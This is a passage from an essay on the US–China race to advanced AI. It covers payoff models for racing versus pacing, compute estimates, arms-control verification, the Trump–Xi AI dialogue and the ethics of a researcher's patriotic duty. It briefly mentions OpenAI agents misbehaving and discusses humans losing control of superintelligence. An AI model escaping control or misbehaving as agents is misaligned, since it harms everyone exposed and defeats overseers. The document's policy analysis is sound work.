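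Supporters of racing answer that slowing AI would also slow safety work, because researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, and those models may eventually do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that technical progress may depend on better models, but point out that controlling AI would solve only part of the problem. Whoever controlled it could still use it to seize power. A frightened rival could start a war, or competing companies and governments could gradually hand so many decisions to AI that people lost the power to take them back. Preventing these things requires laws and treaties, which AI can't speed up the way it might speed up research.

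Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could raise the risk of war by encouraging armies to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. They doubt that China or the United States would readily attack the other over data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But this could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan also makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and a crisis there could become a war without anyone deciding to fight over AI.

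The benefit of winning the race is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to imagine numbered levels of AI capability. Supporters of racing often assume that at some level, the leader can dominate everyone below it. But dominance might require a gap of fifteen levels, such as level 30 against level 15, because a rival one level behind could still defend itself. In that case, a lead of a few months would bring very little advantage.

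A longer lead would also be hard to keep, because rivals could steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security. A company at the highest level could withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

An intelligence explosion could change this, because the leading country might pull far ahead before anyone could steal or copy its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are also most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, and a country that can't control its AI has no advantage to use. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't disprove it, because the country might stay in control, and its victory could then be close to total.

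Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's idea that a leading country could "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. They argue that he has to assume China wouldn't attack first, that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable harm, and that it would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

Racing could also provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument with a series of payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 to account for its extra dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they have doubts about what the winner would gain.

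They say that racing is then no longer the dominant choice, but this is true only if dominance is defined strictly. Racing alone is now worth as much as mutual restraint, and racing still beats holding back if the rival races, so a country would lose nothing by racing and might gain. The result changes only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would make everyone safer. Each country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. They warn readers to look at the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, but that order depends on cooperation working.

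Supporters of racing can ask what happens if China is certain to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it is unrealistic. They believe that China is not racing now and that American restraint would make it less likely to start.

In the worked example, China's response to America's choice could matter even at *r* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.10, where racing seemed best whatever the rival did. If China will certainly race when America does, America gets −77.5 by racing. Pacing is then the better bet if it gives America more than a 17% chance that China will pace too. Pacing can influence China in this way only if China can see that America is pacing and has time to respond.

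### If the rival cheats

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model that supports the opposite conclusion. Economists usually expect a sensible competitor to delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very damaging. The model adds a large prize for coming first, which makes waiting less attractive. A catastrophe would hit both countries alike, so it drops out of each country's comparison between racing and waiting. Both then race for fear of being beaten.

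In the worked example, this is right if one racing country creates all the danger and a second adds none, so that *p* equals *r*. In that case, if the rival is racing, racing too is better by 75(1 − *p*) points, however terrible the catastrophe would be. A country that believes a second racer adds no danger can fear AI as much as Tegmark does and still choose to race.

The question is therefore how much danger a second racer adds. It might add a lot, because a leader with nobody close behind has time to test its models. But it might add very little if one country is reckless enough to cause a disaster by itself, since the other's caution won't prevent it. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of several actors to determine the result for all of them.

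Cheating on an agreement is a real danger. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. That year's agreements on long-range missiles worked better, partly because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite.

AI falls somewhere between the two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier AI may continue to need data centres, which inspectors could find. But inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets inside, which gives governments a reason to refuse inspections. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any restriction on capability would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

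Pacing is harder to check than a ban, because inspectors would have to measure how much of a company's computing went into research. Tags that report each chip's location and use could help. Astral Codex Ten notes that safety advocates already want such tags, which would also make smuggling easier to stop.

Penalties could make up for imperfect inspections. At *r* = 0.05 in the worked example, a country that cheats on a pacing agreement gains 25 points, so a penalty of more than 25 would remove the temptation if cheating were always punished. If inspectors caught cheating only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Economic sanctions are the obvious penalty, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for strong enforcement. Inspectors would also have to catch a cheating country well before it won a decisive strategic advantage, because after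 that it could ignore sanctions.

The country that is behind has the stronger incentive to race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The frontrunner will pause whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4, but the laggard won't pause until *C* passes about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. This is the model's most worrying result for an American, since the United States would be the frontrunner. A very large lead would allow it to pause anyway, but it couldn't assume that China would do the same.

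Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries publish methods for controlling superintelligence, a step that needs no inspectors. Each country has a reason to do this because it would suffer if a rival lost control. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

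Sharing safety research is a good idea, but it could also encourage racing. In the worked example, shared research that cut *r* from 0.08 to 0.05 would again make racing the better choice whatever the rival did. Both countries would then race with *p* still at 0.10, and both would be worse off than if both had paced. A race would be better for both than mutual pacing only if safety research reduced *p* below about 0.005.

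### What caution costs

If caution put America at almost no disadvantage, much of this debate would matter little in practice. Estimates of the disadvantage vary widely, mostly because they cover different kinds of caution.

In 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated the cost of the safety rules then under discussion, which mainly required companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. The post put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. Even at $25 million, testing would cost about a thousandth as much as a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies thought delays and extra staff would bring the total closer to 1%. A later round of rules might add another 1%.

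By that estimate, a tenfold advantage in compute would fall to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips could reduce the advantage far more, from between ten and thirty times to about two. Astral Codex Ten complains that some people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race also support those sales.

These figures are persuasive about testing and disclosure, but they don't cover a limit on the speed of AI development. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, which is about as long as the delay Amodei wants.

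In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) assumed that pacing would make AI safer and asked only whether national security allowed it. Under pacing, companies might, for example, limit the compute they use for research while they go on selling and using AI as before.

He puts America's advantage in compute at about nine to one and thinks it matters more than a lead of a few months in models. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If their models are equally good, the American lab does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips help research less than proportionally. It could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, extend its lead, and still have compute left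 for safety and security.

Parrack also considers the compute left for other work. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one, and China puts half of its compute into research. An American lab could match that research with about half a unit, leaving America roughly 8.5 units to China's half. America would then have 17 times as much compute for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, and some of those AI systems could defend against Chinese ones.

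He adds that rushing can waste time. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If slower development avoided such setbacks, he argues, it might take no longer overall. This is possible, but OpenAI's experience doesn't settle it, because a company that rushes and sometimes has to stop may still make more progress in a year than one that never rushes.

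The nine-to-one ratio is an estimate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, a little over six to one. 80,000 Hours later estimated sixteen to one. The American advantage is large by any of these estimates, but national totals can be misleading.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that China doesn't need as much compute as America if it can give one lab enough to match the best American one. At the time, the leading American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and CSIS judged that China had enough to match them and possibly to keep up as they grew to several hundred thousand. America would find it harder to pool its chips because competing companies own them.

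Parrack counts Chinese pooling of chips and the failure of export controls among the main objections to his argument. CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, so pooling may help China less each year unless it can make or buy many more chips. No pooling was visible by late 2026, though an American slowdown would make it more tempting.

Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing down could also reduce America's influence. He says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model for free. Amodei wants developers to test models before release and withdraw them if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

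Leavy says that China already leads in open models and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. But China gained that lead while American companies were developing their models as fast as they could. American companies could give away more of their older models without racing to build new ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The fifth premise is that no reliable agreement to hold back is available. Its best recent test is the dialogue that Trump and Xi announced alongside the incident hotline in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits.

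The talks between the United States and China are about AI in general, despite their name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The similarity suggests that the governments had at least agreed on the text. Neither passage limits what a country may build, provides for inspections or mentions penalties.

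By November the agenda had become more specific. On the 10th, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were to meet on 18 and 19 November.

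So far this supports the fifth premise, since agreeing to talk about risks is much less than agreeing to hold back. But a government can't know that its rival would refuse limits if it hasn't asked for them, and the statements don't show that either side has asked. Anyone who cites the lack of an agreement as a reason to race should also explain why Washington hasn't sought one.

The dialogue could still affect the choice between racing and pacing, because that choice depends heavily on what each government believes about the risk of losing control of AI. If Chinese officials learned from an incident report that a well-run American lab had nearly lost control of a model, they might raise their own estimate of the danger. Or they might suspect a trick, since a government has a reason to exaggerate its accidents if it wants its rival to slow down. A government that fears looking weak might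 instead hide them.

Shared testing methods avoid some of this difficulty. Chinese researchers could run an American test on their own models and believe the result without trusting Washington. They would then know more about the danger of racing, but not whether American companies were slowing down. To find that out, the two countries would need a way to check how much compute each other's labs use for research. Neither the September statements nor Bessent's list includes one.

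## How the argument turns work into a duty

Governments decide whether to race China to advanced AI or move more slowly, but a researcher with a job offer from an AI company has to decide whether to take it. She could believe that the United States must stay ahead of China and still prefer to spend the next ten years on malaria vaccines. To persuade her, proponents have to show that she ought to do the work herself, not only that her country needs it done. They rarely argue for that step directly. They usually begin with a threat so large that ordinary preferences about work start to look selfish.

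### From a threat to a duty

Aschenbrenner makes every step of this argument in *The free world must prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China. He begins by writing that the race will decide "whether freedom and democracy can survive for the next century and beyond". He then reminds his readers, "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence."

In the chapter, "we" sometimes means the free world, sometimes the United States, and sometimes the AI researchers of San Francisco, whom he accuses of ignoring national security. A reader who agrees that the free world must act can end up agreeing, without noticing the shift, that a few thousand engineers must.

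Aschenbrenner also makes each of those engineers seem hard to replace. In the introduction to the series, he guesses that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understand what is coming. If he is right, none of them can safely leave the problem to somebody else. They also have to hurry, because "every month of lead will matter". He warned in June 2024 that American companies would leak their key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. This urgency discourages people from spending a year or two checking whether the premises are true.

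By this point in the argument, refusing to help looks frivolous. Aschenbrenner writes that America won't secure peace and freedom "by just building the best AI girlfriend apps", and concludes that American AI labs "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". This duty falls on companies, and a company can sign a contract with the Pentagon without any particular person having to join it. Elsewhere in the series, he tells his colleagues that they will have a duty to serve, but he means after the government calls on them. He doesn't claim in either passage that anyone ought to take a job at an AI company now, though a reader could easily think he does.

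Companies make the appeal more briefly. Wang's advertisement about winning the "AI War" implied that there was a side to join. In the spring of 2025, Palantir's recruiting posters at American universities opened with "A moment of reckoning has arrived for the West", a sentence from a book its chief executive had just published.

### A debt to the state

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, a Palantir executive, write that Silicon Valley's engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the size of the threat, but Karp and Zamiska also argue that the engineers owe the country for its help. Washington paid for much of the early work. Fairchild, the company whose semiconductor division helped to found Silicon Valley, built equipment for CIA spy satellites, and for a time Santa Clara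 County produced all of the Navy's ballistic missiles. The Air Force supported Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on how people and computers might think together. The industry then turned to advertising, photo-sharing and food delivery, and forgot the government's help. Karp and Zamiska want it to "support the state that made its rise possible".

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955. It holds that people who benefit from a scheme that others have made sacrifices to maintain should make sacrifices for it too. The principle is respectable, and it explains why dodging taxes is wrong even if nobody notices. *Book Notes: The Technological Republic*, a review on the blog The Scholar's Stage, states the book's version bluntly: "The American nation should demand the loyalty of those who prosper most".

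Fair play requires people to contribute but doesn't specify how. Karp and Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley has neglected medicine and education as well as the armed forces, so on their own account a researcher could repay the debt by curing a disease. The history they tell is also consistent with this. They trace the partnership between science and the state to a letter Franklin Roosevelt sent his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, in November 1944, asking how the country could use the lessons of wartime research in peacetime, including for public health.

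Karp and Zamiska describe refusal to do military work as timidity. They write that the best programmers have never experienced a war and would rather "retreat into the perceived safety of building another app" than risk their friends' disapproval by working for the military, which leaves others to defend the country. This must be true of some engineers, but it doesn't account for those who have thought about military work and decided that it is wrong, or who think a particular weapon would make the country less safe.

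Palantir would gain if engineers accepted the argument. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, says the book builds slowly to the conclusion that Palantir is the answer. She also cites Adam Smith, who didn't expect merchants to care much about their nation. She thinks it is culture's job to encourage them to use their wealth for the nation. A government that agreed with her might try to make public work more attractive to engineers before accusing them of ingratitude.

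### Amodei's own reasons

Amodei explains his own decision in less warlike terms in his November 2026 essay. He trained as a biologist and hoped to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. He joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the fastest way to find them. He soon realised that AI would also bring serious risks, and he describes "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

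Part of his answer was that the danger depends on how people build AI. Careful builders could make AI safer, even at other companies, by publishing safety methods and showing that responsible practices were affordable. Later in the essay, he cites authoritarian states as one of three reasons for not stopping development. The decision he describes was mostly about medicine and safety.

He had said much the same in 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He recalled that he and his co-founders had realised by about 2020 that AI would have serious national security implications, but said they left OpenAI because they thought its leaders weren't serious enough about building AI properly. He brought up China only when the interviewer asked about DeepSeek, and said its success worried him.

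Amodei also writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. As chief executive, he has an interest in believing this. Anthropic has argued for a democratic lead in more detail than any other company, but if he is right, many of its researchers joined for a reason other than patriotism.

Amodei's account shows, at most, that working on frontier AI is permissible and perhaps admirable. Calling it a duty is a stronger claim, because it makes refusal wrong. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. People can attach that kind of condition to a job they have chosen, but not usually to military service. The premises of the race argument could be true and still support only the weaker conclusion that a person who wants to do this work has a good reason to do it.

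### How an issue becomes an emergency

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how talk of survival changes what people will accept, a process it calls securitisation. Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable (the "referent object"), usually the state. If the audience agrees, it will accept measures that it would reject in ordinary politics, such as secrecy, conscription or detention without trial.

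The number of deaths does not decide which issues go through this process. In every year since 2001, road accidents have killed more than ten times as many Americans as the attacks of 11 September did, but only the attacks led to mass surveillance and a war in Afghanistan.

It is normally governments that take the extraordinary measures, but the race argument extends the idea to individual careers. In ordinary times, people in free countries may choose their own work, and they are not usually blamed for preferring video games to missile defence. In an emergency, others expect them to drop what they are doing and help.

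In 2023 Nathan Sears, a political scientist, used the theory to ask why governments so often fail to deal with threats to humanity as a whole. He studied ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each, some people argued that humanity was under threat and everyone should show restraint, while others argued that their nation was under threat and needed strength against its rivals. Sears found that great powers usually failed to remove the danger when they favored the national argument. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the superpowers couldn't agree and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments did better with the ozone layer, whose destruction would have given neither superpower a military advantage.

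Aschenbrenner's writing mostly fits the national version. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". One critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". He presents China as the main threat and calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". If Sears is right, this kind of language makes such a treaty harder to reach, which is one more way race framing could be self-fulfilling.

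Aschenbrenner does worry about humanity, and he wants a lead partly so that America has room to slow down for safety. He would say that an American lead is humanity's best protection. Sears also had only ten cases, and the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Governments may talk about national survival because a technology makes a good weapon, and good weapons are hard to control no matter how people talk about them.

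Some military writers combine the two versions. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy", a philosophy of war for a technology that could end the world. It would help the "Free World" win the AGI race and survive the dangers any winner would face. The article argues that the military profession should advise policymakers and companies on this, which gives officers a duty of their own.

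Securitisation theory gives a researcher a reason to notice when talk of an emergency is replacing an argument about what she personally should do. She cannot use it to determine whether the threat is real. British leaders, for example, were right when they presented Germany as a threat to national survival in 1940.

### When a worthy cause excuses harm

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people who consider themselves decent come to do harm. One mechanism he described was moral justification, in which people come to see harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose and so do it without the guilt that would normally stop them. He gave the example of Alvin York, an American who didn't want to fight in the First World War because of his religion. York's battalion commander quoted the Bible to persuade him that a Christian could fight and kill. York prayed over the question at length,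 went to France and became one of the most famous soldiers of the war. His values had not changed much, but he now thought killing could be consistent with them.

An AI researcher might refuse to work on a product with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe if the only reason to build it were profit, but accept the same odds to protect democracy. Bandura described other mechanisms that make such risks easier to accept, including comparison with something worse. For example, an AI company may seem careful compared with the Chinese Communist Party, even if it seems reckless compared with a drug company.

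This explains how people can feel comfortable doing harm, but it doesn't show that their cause is bad. Some causes do justify harm, and York's commander may have been right. A more useful question is whether a person would still change course in response to evidence. Someone who cites China as a reason to build quickly should be willing to slow down if they learn that Chinese companies are further behind than expected, or that the newest models are harder to control. Amodei responded this way when he changed his mind about pace. A person whose plans would be the same whatever happened in China or in the lab is probably using the cause as an excuse.

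### Whether a country's need creates an obligation

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to join the Free French forces in England. But his mother had nobody else, and the student thought losing him would plunge her into despair. France's need was about as great as a country's can be, and the cause was just, but Sartre still thought no general rule could tell the student what to do.

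A country can need more people in a job without each capable person having a duty to take it. Many countries are short of nurses, and nobody concludes that everyone who could become a nurse must. A country's claim on a person is stronger the harder that person is to replace, which is why Aschenbrenner's few hundred people matter so much to his argument. A handful of researchers may be that hard to replace. But if someone declines a post and the company has a good second candidate, the country loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed.

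A private company also lacks a state's authority to assign duties. A soldier takes an oath, obeys officers who answer to an elected government, and is subject to military law, whereas an AI researcher obeys executives who answer to a board and investors. In June 2025 the US Army made four people from the technology industry lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. The commissions gave military duties to those four, but not to their employees.

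The companies and the government disagree about what the country needs. The White House wants American AI to advance quickly, while Anthropic has chosen to delay its next flagship model. A researcher who owes obedience to the elected government should object to the delay. If she instead owes loyalty to the country's real interests, she has to work out what those are, and the appeal to patriotism doesn't help her do that.

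### The same duty in Hangzhou

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, studied at Zhejiang University, a public university in Hangzhou, where his company is based. If a state can demand help from the engineers whose success it made possible, he and his staff owe a debt to China. *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025), a review from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that China and Russia are already recruiting their brightest minds for national projects. Karp and Zamiska's readers may take that as a reason for Americans to do the same, but their argument can also give Chinese readers a reason to work on China's projects.

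A researcher at DeepSeek can make Aschenbrenner's argument almost word for word. A foreign power says that it must win and that its rivals will have to accept its terms, and it is already withholding the chips that China needs. China has little time and few people who can build frontier models, so a talented engineer who works on shopping apps is leaving the defence of the country to others. Each side's duty makes the other side look more threatening. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already identified the fear of being inferior to other countries as an essential motive for AI research, and argued that the race had intensified in-group and out-group thinking.

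Telling researchers they have a duty to win also makes it harder for the two countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. When a government sees the other country's researchers being told this, it has less reason to expect that country to hold back.

Aschenbrenner has a reply that Karp and Zamiska cannot easily draw from their debt argument. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and wants institutions that let people disagree and correct their mistakes. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could permanently end this, using police robots that never disobey and lie detectors that expose every dissenter. On this view, a researcher who helped the Communist Party gain that power could not claim the same duty, because the work would help suppress free institutions rather than protect them.

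That is a good answer to the claim that both researchers are equally justified, but the Chinese researcher could still feel just as obliged, so both sides may still race. The answer also changes what the American owes. Someone who has a duty to free institutions, and to America only because it upholds them, would have to reconsider if the American government stopped respecting elections or used AI to watch its own people. Karp and Zamiska connect the nation with individual rights, which they say made Silicon Valley possible. But they ask engineers to serve the state now, and the engineers would have to judge for themselves whether it still protects those rights.

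### Researchers from other countries

Many of the people whom Aschenbrenner and Karp address did not grow up in the United States. The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied the Chinese economy. It covered researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced 11 recruits. The New York Times later reported that all 11 were immigrants and that seven had been born in China.

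These figures count people by birthplace or education, and some of them have since become American citizens. AI companies do not generally publish how many of their researchers are citizens, so there is no reliable current figure for citizenship. Even so, a large share of the field must still think of the United States as someone else's country when they hear "our country needs you."

Karp and Zamiska could rightly say that many immigrants have also benefited from America, sometimes more than people born there. Some feel that debt strongly, but an immigrant may also owe a debt to another state that paid for her schooling, and may be living in America on a visa that the government can refuse to renew. Fair play usually assumes that people who share a scheme's burdens also share its benefits. Someone who can't vote, can't get a security clearance and might have to leave next year has a weaker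 obligation to defend the state than a citizen, though she might have just as much reason to defend democracy.

The argument can also drive such people away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Anthropic's models, left for Google DeepMind in 2025. He attributed about 40% of his decision to his strong disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. Talent is supposed to be scarce, so a patriotic appeal that drives away as many researchers as it attracts does not help the country.

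### Serving a legitimate state

Suppose an American researcher takes a job in AI because the country needs it, and the result is a catastrophe. She may be less to blame because she was serving a legitimate democracy. Soldiers often defend themselves this way, and philosophers disagree about how much it excuses them.

Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers are responsible for how they fight but not for the war itself, which their political leaders chose. A soldier on the unjust side who obeys the rules of war therefore has the same standing as a soldier on the just side. Walzer's reasons are mostly about how little choice soldiers have. Their states conscript them or appeal to their loyalty, and they rarely know enough to judge whether the war is just.

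Jeff McMahan rejected this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). He argued that people who fight for an unjust cause do wrong when they kill those justly defending themselves, even if they follow every rule. Fear, pressure or honest ignorance may excuse them in part, but an order from a legitimate government does not make an unjust killing right. He also thought soldiers should be suspicious of their own side's claims, because wars are rarely just on both sides and sometimes just on neither.

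Walzer's view protects AI researchers less than it might seem to, because nobody conscripts them, they can find other well-paid work, and they know more about the dangers of AI than the officials who urge them on. It would also protect a Chinese researcher as fully as an American, so it can't show that the American's work is better. On McMahan's view, the American could be fully justified while her Chinese counterpart was not, but only if the cause were just and the danger to others proportionate. She would have to examine the premises of the race argument herself.

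A researcher's work also differs from a soldier's in whom it endangers. A democracy can ask its citizens to accept risks for their common defence because they chose the government and share in what it protects. If American engineers lost control of a superintelligence, people in Brazil and Indonesia would be in as much danger as people in Ohio, but they would have had no vote on whether to take the risk. The state's legitimacy among its own citizens doesn't give a researcher permission to endanger people in other countries.

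Walzer did allow that an extreme threat can override normal limits. He called this a supreme emergency, and thought Britain might have been in one when it began bombing German cities, while it stood alone and had no other way to hit back at a Nazi regime that threatened civilisation. The danger had to be both close and exceptionally terrible, and he thought the excuse no longer held by about the summer of 1942, once Britain had powerful allies. The threat Aschenbrenner describes is terrible enough to qualify, but whether it is close enough, and whether reckless speed is the only defence, depends on evidence that China is about to win. The evidence so far suggests that China is several months behind and has far less compute.

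### What citizens do owe

Engineers may still owe their country something, even if these objections are right. People who live under free institutions benefit from the work of soldiers, judges, election officials and taxpayers, and those institutions can fail if everyone leaves their defence to somebody else. Citizens accept jury duty for this reason, and most democracies have conscripted soldiers at some time. Refusing all military work while relying on an army's protection places a burden on others.

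An unusual skill can turn this general obligation into a specific one. If a child is drowning and only one person on the beach can swim well, that person cannot say that the duty to rescue children falls on society as a whole. Proponents can argue that AI researchers are in the swimmer's position because the threat is real, few others can help, and they would be well paid for work that involves far less sacrifice than democracies have asked of infantrymen.

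In the analogy, the swimmer's duty also depends on being able to save the child without endangering everyone else on the beach. Someone who thinks that racing would probably lead to loss of control can accept the duty to defend free institutions and still conclude that she should refuse to race. Tegmark could make that argument, and it would be as patriotic as Aschenbrenner's.

A researcher who accepts the threat could meet the obligation by working on security, testing models, helping the government enforce chip controls, or building the verification tools that an agreement with China would need. Aschenbrenner himself thought securing the labs was the most urgent task. Some of this work would probably do more for the country than adding another engineer to a training team, with much less risk of making AI harder to control. In its most defensible form, the duty is to do something useful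 with a rare ability, and building the most powerful model possible is one of several ways to do that.

### Whether the framing persuades

The race argument might make people more willing to build AI even if it doesn't show that they ought to. Surveys can't settle whether it has this effect. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, but the survey didn't test whether hearing about a race had led them to think so. An experiment can test this better by randomly choosing which people hear the argument.

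GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one such experiment, part of a survey of 2,000 American adults in 2018. Everybody read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

- One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
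- One warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

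The nationalist article did little to change either answer. Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many apparently saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

The experiment did not cleanly test whether talking about a race loses support, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. GovAI could therefore measure what the nationalist article added to race framing, but not how race framing affects people who would not otherwise have thought of AI as a contest. GovAI made six comparisons, covering two answers for each of three articles. If each had a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, and they were independent, the chance of at least one false result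 would be about 26%. It is also odd that the Hawking article, which gave much the same warning, did not have a similar effect.

The question about investment was specifically about military AI, and 2018 was more than four years before ChatGPT made the technology familiar. People might well react differently to talk of an AI race now.

The respondents were also members of the public, not AI researchers. Researchers know the technology, depend on it for their income, and have probably heard the argument about China many times. RAND found that people more familiar with AI were more likely to think American leadership vital, but were no more worried about China leading. Fear of China might therefore have little to do with why people who know AI want America ahead. But RAND asked ordinary Americans how familiar they were with things like ChatGPT and self-driving cars, so the finding may not apply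 to people who train frontier models. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers to read the race argument and then asked whether they felt a duty to build advanced AI.

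## How duty protects researchers from disapproval

Even if the race argument gives researchers no duty to build advanced AI, it could make others slower to blame them for building it. A researcher who thinks she is defending democracy may care less what her colleagues think of her job, and colleagues who half agree with her may keep their objections to themselves. The argument would then protect her from professional stigma, where colleagues think less of her, avoid her or penalise her for her work.

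### What professional stigma needs

People in a profession can disgrace a colleague only if most of them share the rule she broke, they find out what she did, and some of them are willing to penalize her, perhaps by refusing to hire her or to write papers with her.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. Most geneticists already thought it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos. Within days, more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning his work. His university fired him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

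Stigma is much weaker when colleagues can't see the work. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to take part in executions, but some do anyway, and their colleagues seldom learn who they are because many states keep the names of execution staff secret.

### How patriotism could weaken it

Most people believe they owe their country some loyalty. A researcher who appeals to that belief can say that a more important rule overrides her profession's, without having to argue that her profession's rule is wrong.

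*Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957) described this move among young American offenders. The two sociologists noticed that delinquents often felt guilty when caught, admired honest people and refused to steal from friends. They concluded that most delinquents accept society's rules but learn excuses for breaking them in particular cases, and often make these excuses before the offence. One excuse is the "appeal to higher loyalties", in which a boy justifies breaking the law by saying he has to help a friend. He still believes in the law but puts loyalty to his friend first.

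In their examples, the higher loyalty is to a smaller group, such as a gang or a set of brothers, at the expense of society. A patriot's country is much larger than a profession, but it is still the smaller group if the rule is that nobody should put all of humanity at risk. An engineer who accepts that risk for America's sake would then fit the original description well.

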